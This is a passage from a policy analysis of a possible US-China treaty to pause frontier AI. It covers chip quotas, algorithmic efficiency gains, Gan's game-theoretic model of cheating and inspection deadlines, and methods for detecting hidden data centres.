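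Influential Chinese experts also oppose a general slowdown in AI. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants evidence and market forces to set the pace. At the same event, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. MIRI's team uses the same uncertainty to justify limiting training runs before anyone knows they are dangerous.

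There are signs of greater concern within the Party. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, though it didn't call for a slowdown. Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If officials share that view, they have little reason to accept such a demanding agreement. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to sign.

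If Beijing became worried enough, the yearly chip quotas would probably be the best thing to bargain over. America could offer a generous quota in return for keeping its veto over equipment. China would then have more chips while the agreement lasted, but would still depend on foreign factories if the agreement collapsed.

### Would America accept Chinese factories under inspection?

American policy is moving in the opposite direction from MIRI's draft. The MATCH Act would try to weaken China's chip factories by cutting off machines and repairs, whereas the draft would let the factories keep running in return for inspections that show America what they make. Inspectors could replace the conflicting estimates of Huawei's output with a count, which would greatly help a government trying to maintain a particular compute ratio.

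A limit on production would also cut American output more than Chinese output. If each country could only replace its worn-out chips, Huawei would have to cut its 2026 output by a little over half, while Nvidia's American supply would fall by almost 90 percent. America would keep its 7.5 to 1 advantage but lose most of an industry that Trump sees as driving the stock market.

One of the drawbacks Scher and colleagues list is that the draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That seems too strong if America keeps its existing models and most of the chips, but America would give up the chance to extend its lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but a ban in one country would be much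 easier to legislate than shared control of its data centres.

A deal is also harder to reach because the race is close. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He suspects the modest results of the September summit were already near the most the two governments could agree on.

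### Why better software means fewer chips

A limit on chips gets weaker as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a secret project could train the same model in the same time with a third as many chips as the year before.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train with today's methods (an invented figure). In the table, a hypothetical violator trains for 100 days and runs its chips at half their theoretical speed.

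| Years after the agreement starts | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 23,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 32 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²² | 11 |

By the seventh year, the project would fit in a cluster too small to need a declared site. Inspectors could look for smaller clusters, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the authors doubt is feasible and consider undesirable. They propose restricting the research instead. If that halved the pace of progress, the project would take about 13 years to get below the limit, rather than six to seven.

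Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. Inspectors might get no warning of another such jump. America's larger stock of chips would also offer less protection, because a country that needs only 290 chips can find them whether it owns two million or fourteen million.

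### Freezing hardware and releasing software slowly

Tom Davidson, in a proposal for Forethought, would accept some of this risk. Governments would first ban new compute and new chip factories, then let software improve slowly. MIRI's team would stop both hardware growth and software progress, because stopping only one lets AI advance through the other. Davidson wants AI to advance, but at a pace that governments can control.

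The main advantage of freezing hardware is that much less compute would accumulate than under Plan A, so the race would be slower if the agreement broke down. Governments could also change course more easily, since permitting more chips later is simpler than destroying data centres, though installing the chips would take time.

The plan would probably also keep more of America's advantage. If companies could install new chips only to replace old ones, the US-to-China ratio would stay near 10 to 1 on Plan A's figures, which would give Beijing less reason to agree.

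One drawback is that secret projects could copy new algorithms. Even if software improved at half its usual pace, ten years of progress would cut the compute a secret project needed by a factor of about 240. To limit this, Davidson suggests better security, methods that need very large clusters, and software designed to run badly on the chips that secret projects are likely to have.

Models might also become harder to oversee, because developers with a fixed amount of compute may turn to models that reason in neuralese, which people can't read. Davidson replies that researchers will have to make such models safe eventually, and could start with help from weaker models they understand. He isn't sure which order is safer. His plan would also depend even more than Plan A on regulators judging correctly which new algorithms are dangerous.

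## How long an agreement could last while compute grows

A joint pause keeps the gap between American and Chinese models from changing. But unless the pause also covers hardware, both countries keep adding chips, and a secret programme that starts two years in has far more compute than one that starts on the first day. The later programme needs less time to reach the frontier, which leaves the other country less time to notice and respond. Gan calculates how quickly that time shrinks and how long inspections could still detect a secret programme early enough.

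In Gan's main example, where compute doubles every six months, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need only 5.7 months. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breach, they would find a programme that began at the start of the pause before it caught up, but not one that began a year later.

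The example covers a 36-month pause, but Plan A's pause at expert level lasts five years. If compute kept doubling every six months for five years, Gan's equation for the follower would give a window of about one month by the end.

### What a government gains by cheating

Gan treats the pause as a game in which each government chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. Survival is worth 1 point to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one advances while the other pauses. A country loses 0.8 points for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

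| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each government gets a higher payoff by advancing than by pausing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

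If inspections uncover cheating early enough, the honest country can restart in time to make it a race, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when *p* is above about 32 percent. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that imperfect verification technology can deter a country that needs to keep its cheating secret.

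Inspections must also cost each country no more than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing, or it will refuse the agreement. In Gan's example, halving the average time to discover a breach doubles the cost of inspections. The next table shows the slowest inspections that would still deter cheating.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time to discover a breach | Cost to each country |
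|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two governments would rather race than pay for them. They might race earlier, because neither benefits from pausing if it expects the other to advance.

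A 32 percent chance of discovery is a low standard, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to discover a breach within about five months on average. By Gan's figures, each country would lose 5.2 points to inspections that fast, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

### What moves the date

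| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's time to respond also shrinks | 12.4 |

The cost of inspections has the largest effect on how long the agreement lasts. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement works until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. With a longer pause, the same equation shows the agreement working until about month 37. For the agreement to last five years, inspections would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the main example.

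Gan's cost figure is probably too high if it refers only to money. Even at the start of the pause, inspections cost each country 0.86 points, slightly more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing AI in a race. Inspecting data centres should be much cheaper than building and running them. The figure makes more sense if governments also count the harm from secrets that inspectors might learn, but Gan leaves this out. An article in War on the Rocks warns that better AI analysis would help inspectors detect breaches but also let them infer more about unrelated activities. Domestic opponents could use the remaining uncertainty to demand more checks.

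Shared safety research extends the agreement by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the follower's safety research normally proceeds at half the leader's pace. If the follower matched the leader, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about a third. Applying this reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the shortest workable window from 6.9 to 5.4 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer than in the main example if this added less than 27 percent to the cost of inspections.

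How long the agreement works also depends on what each country expects from a race. If the leader would win 60 percent of the control over the future instead of half, the agreement works only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less by cooperating. An American lead could help the agreement by giving America more time to respond, but it could also hurt it by making China more willing to cheat. Gan examines the two effects separately and doesn't estimate which would be stronger.

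How long an agreement could last also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In Gan's simulations of development, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80 percent. If governments believed that, an honest country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous, so the agreement would work from month 6.1 until month 10.4. If a race carried only a 28 percent risk, the countries would gain so little by pausing that the agreement would work only until month 0.1.

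All of these dates come from one economist's working paper, and nobody has tested the model against a real agreement. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs as illustrations. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the results himself. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that governments don't renegotiate. False alarms could make cooperation harder, and repeated renewals could make it easier. The dates are useful for comparing changes to an agreement, but they don't predict how long one would last.

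### When the follower has more compute

The follower in the main example relies mostly on copying, and its own research corresponds to only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, far below the 8 to 20 percent estimated for China. Gan has a simpler equation for a follower that does all its own research. With a six-month lag, and on Gan's assumptions about compute, it becomes

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12) / √c)

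where *T* is the catch-up time in months, *d* is the number of months since the pause began, and *c* is the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. The 0.293 represents the lag. For a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute, √c is 0.5, and the catch-up time at the start of the pause is 12 × log₂(1.586), or 8.0 months.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after a year | Last month the agreement works | Same, with inspections at half the cost |
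|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11.3 months | 6.6 months | 11 | 25 |
| 25 percent | 8.0 months | 4.4 months | 3 | 17 |
| 57 percent | 5.7 months | 3.1 months | Never works | 10 |
| 100 percent | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | Never works | 5 |

Gan reports the catch-up times for equal compute. The first three rows and all the dates in the last column are new calculations from the same equation. A follower with equal compute closes a six-month gap in less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

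The third row matches the ratio of 1.75 to 1 that Plan A reaches in 2040, which gives the follower 57 percent of the leader's compute. Going from 10 to 57 percent cuts the follower's catch-up time in half. If the follower stayed at 10 percent, its catch-up time would also be cut in half after about 15 months of ordinary growth, because its stock of chips would grow while the frontier stood still. A government that tracked only the ratio between the two countries would miss the effect of this growth.

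The equation leaves out copying, so it overestimates how long a follower with little compute takes to catch up. Without copying, a follower would need about half the leader's compute to stay six months behind. In Gan's fuller model, a follower with about 7 percent of the leader's compute catches up in 9.1 months, compared with 12.7 in the equation. A follower with about 18 percent catches up in 7.6 months, compared with 9.2. An agreement works only until month 8.0 with the first follower and month 2.5 with the second.

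Those two cases are close to the range of estimates for China's compute. So if Chinese laboratories used their chips as productively as American laboratories do, an agreement would last well under a year on Gan's own assumptions, instead of 18.9 months. Huawei's weaker software should lengthen that somewhat. Cheaper inspections would help more, because at half the cost an agreement could begin even between countries with equal compute.

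### Whether a temporary lead is enough

Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival's models pass its own. But in the main example, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches top-expert level first. Gan acknowledges that this follower's cheating wouldn't be decisive if all that mattered were reaching that level first. The shrinking window matters only if the follower can do something important with its temporary lead.

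But by the same equations, a follower with more than about 6 percent of the leader's compute would finish first if the leader waited that long. The next table shows how late the leader could restart and still finish first if the follower began cheating on the first day.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Follower reaches the frozen frontier | Latest restart that lets the leader finish first |
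|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Month 11.3 | Month 31 |
| 25 percent | Month 8.0 | Month 21 |
| 57 percent | Month 5.7 | Month 12 |
| 100 percent | Month 4.4 | Month 4.4 |

Copying would make the deadlines in the last column slightly earlier. The compute gap is much more valuable if only finishing first counts. With ten times the follower's compute, the leader could be behind for more than a year and a half and still win, whereas with equal compute it would lose as soon as it was passed.

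A follower could use a temporary lead most quickly in areas that require little new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes the view that the first country to build superintelligence would gain major military advantages, including new kinds of cyber attack. An expert-level model isn't superintelligence, but a country could still use one to find and exploit software flaws in weeks instead of years.

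Most weapons take longer to develop and build. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI making research into undersea sensing ten times as fast. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of ordinary research, perhaps enough to find the submarines that now carry a country's most secure nuclear weapons. But a navy would still have to build and install the sensors, and its rival might catch up before it finished.

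Gan also considers two countries with equal models and compute. Either could overtake the other immediately, so no amount of inspection would help if overtaking alone gave a decisive advantage. If a cheater needed a six-month lead for that advantage, the agreement still couldn't start at Gan's prices. It would work until month 12.4 if the cheater needed a 12-month lead, and until month 22.8 if it needed an 18-month lead.

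War on the Rocks says the US and China could plausibly agree to declare large training runs if, among other conditions, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Governments that didn't expect this would also have less reason to cheat on a pause. If they thought a few months' lead could be decisive, they would need faster inspections and would probably find it harder to agree on them.

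### How quickly inspectors could find a breach

With Gan's payoffs, inspections deter cheating if the average time to discover a breach is no more than 2.6 times the response window. A 12-month window allows 31 months, a 4.4-month window allows about 12, and the one-month window at the end of a five-year pause allows less than three. Nobody has run such inspections, so there is no measured detection time to compare these with. Research on verification mostly estimates how large a site would have to be for inspectors to find it, not how long finding it would take.

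*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can usually detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide it. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on the building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a government tried to conceal its chips, inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

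Electricity use is another clue. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). A government might keep that demand off the grid by generating its own power. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce as much. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so after three years a new site with the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts.

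The next table gives estimates of how long hidden sites would need to reach a frontier frozen at the start of the pause if each starts six months behind, uses all its chips for research and gets no new ones. The estimates also assume that the leader has as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and was using half of it for research before the pause.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Chance of finding them | Catch-up time without copying | Catch-up time with copying at Gan's rate |
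|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Good if nobody hides them, uncertain otherwise | 47 months | 17 months |
| 100,000 | Fairly good, but not certain | 15 months | 9 months |
| 1 million | Unknown, but they would probably need several sites | 5 months | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after investigators traced as many as they could to their owners. Public investigations have documented fewer than half of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China. This suggests finding chips through public records can be slow, although treaty inspectors would have powers that journalists and prosecutors lack.

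The catch-up times in the table are much shorter than the decade or more that Astral Codex Ten reports for a secret project under Plan A. That estimate is the time until an intelligence explosion gives China a decisive advantage, whereas the table gives the time until the secret project matches models that already exist. Whether the relevant deadline is ten months or ten years therefore depends on what a country could do with a temporary lead.

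If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a secret site can't add to the chips it had at the start, so its catch-up time stays roughly constant throughout the pause. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Gan's shrinking window applies mainly when a country secretly uses its growing stock of declared chips for forbidden research.

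Inspectors already know where those chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using cameras to make sure nobody moves or tampers with them, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart add interviews and whistleblowers, which they think an agreement could start using within a year. Staff may be the best source of early warning, because a large research programme needs many people who know what it is doing.

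*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that auditors with full access to the major AI companies could replace monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. Auditors in the right meetings might notice forbidden research within weeks, fast enough for almost every window in Gan's paper. But they would also see a company's most valuable secrets, and governments and companies could lose far more from that exposure than they spend on the auditors' salaries.
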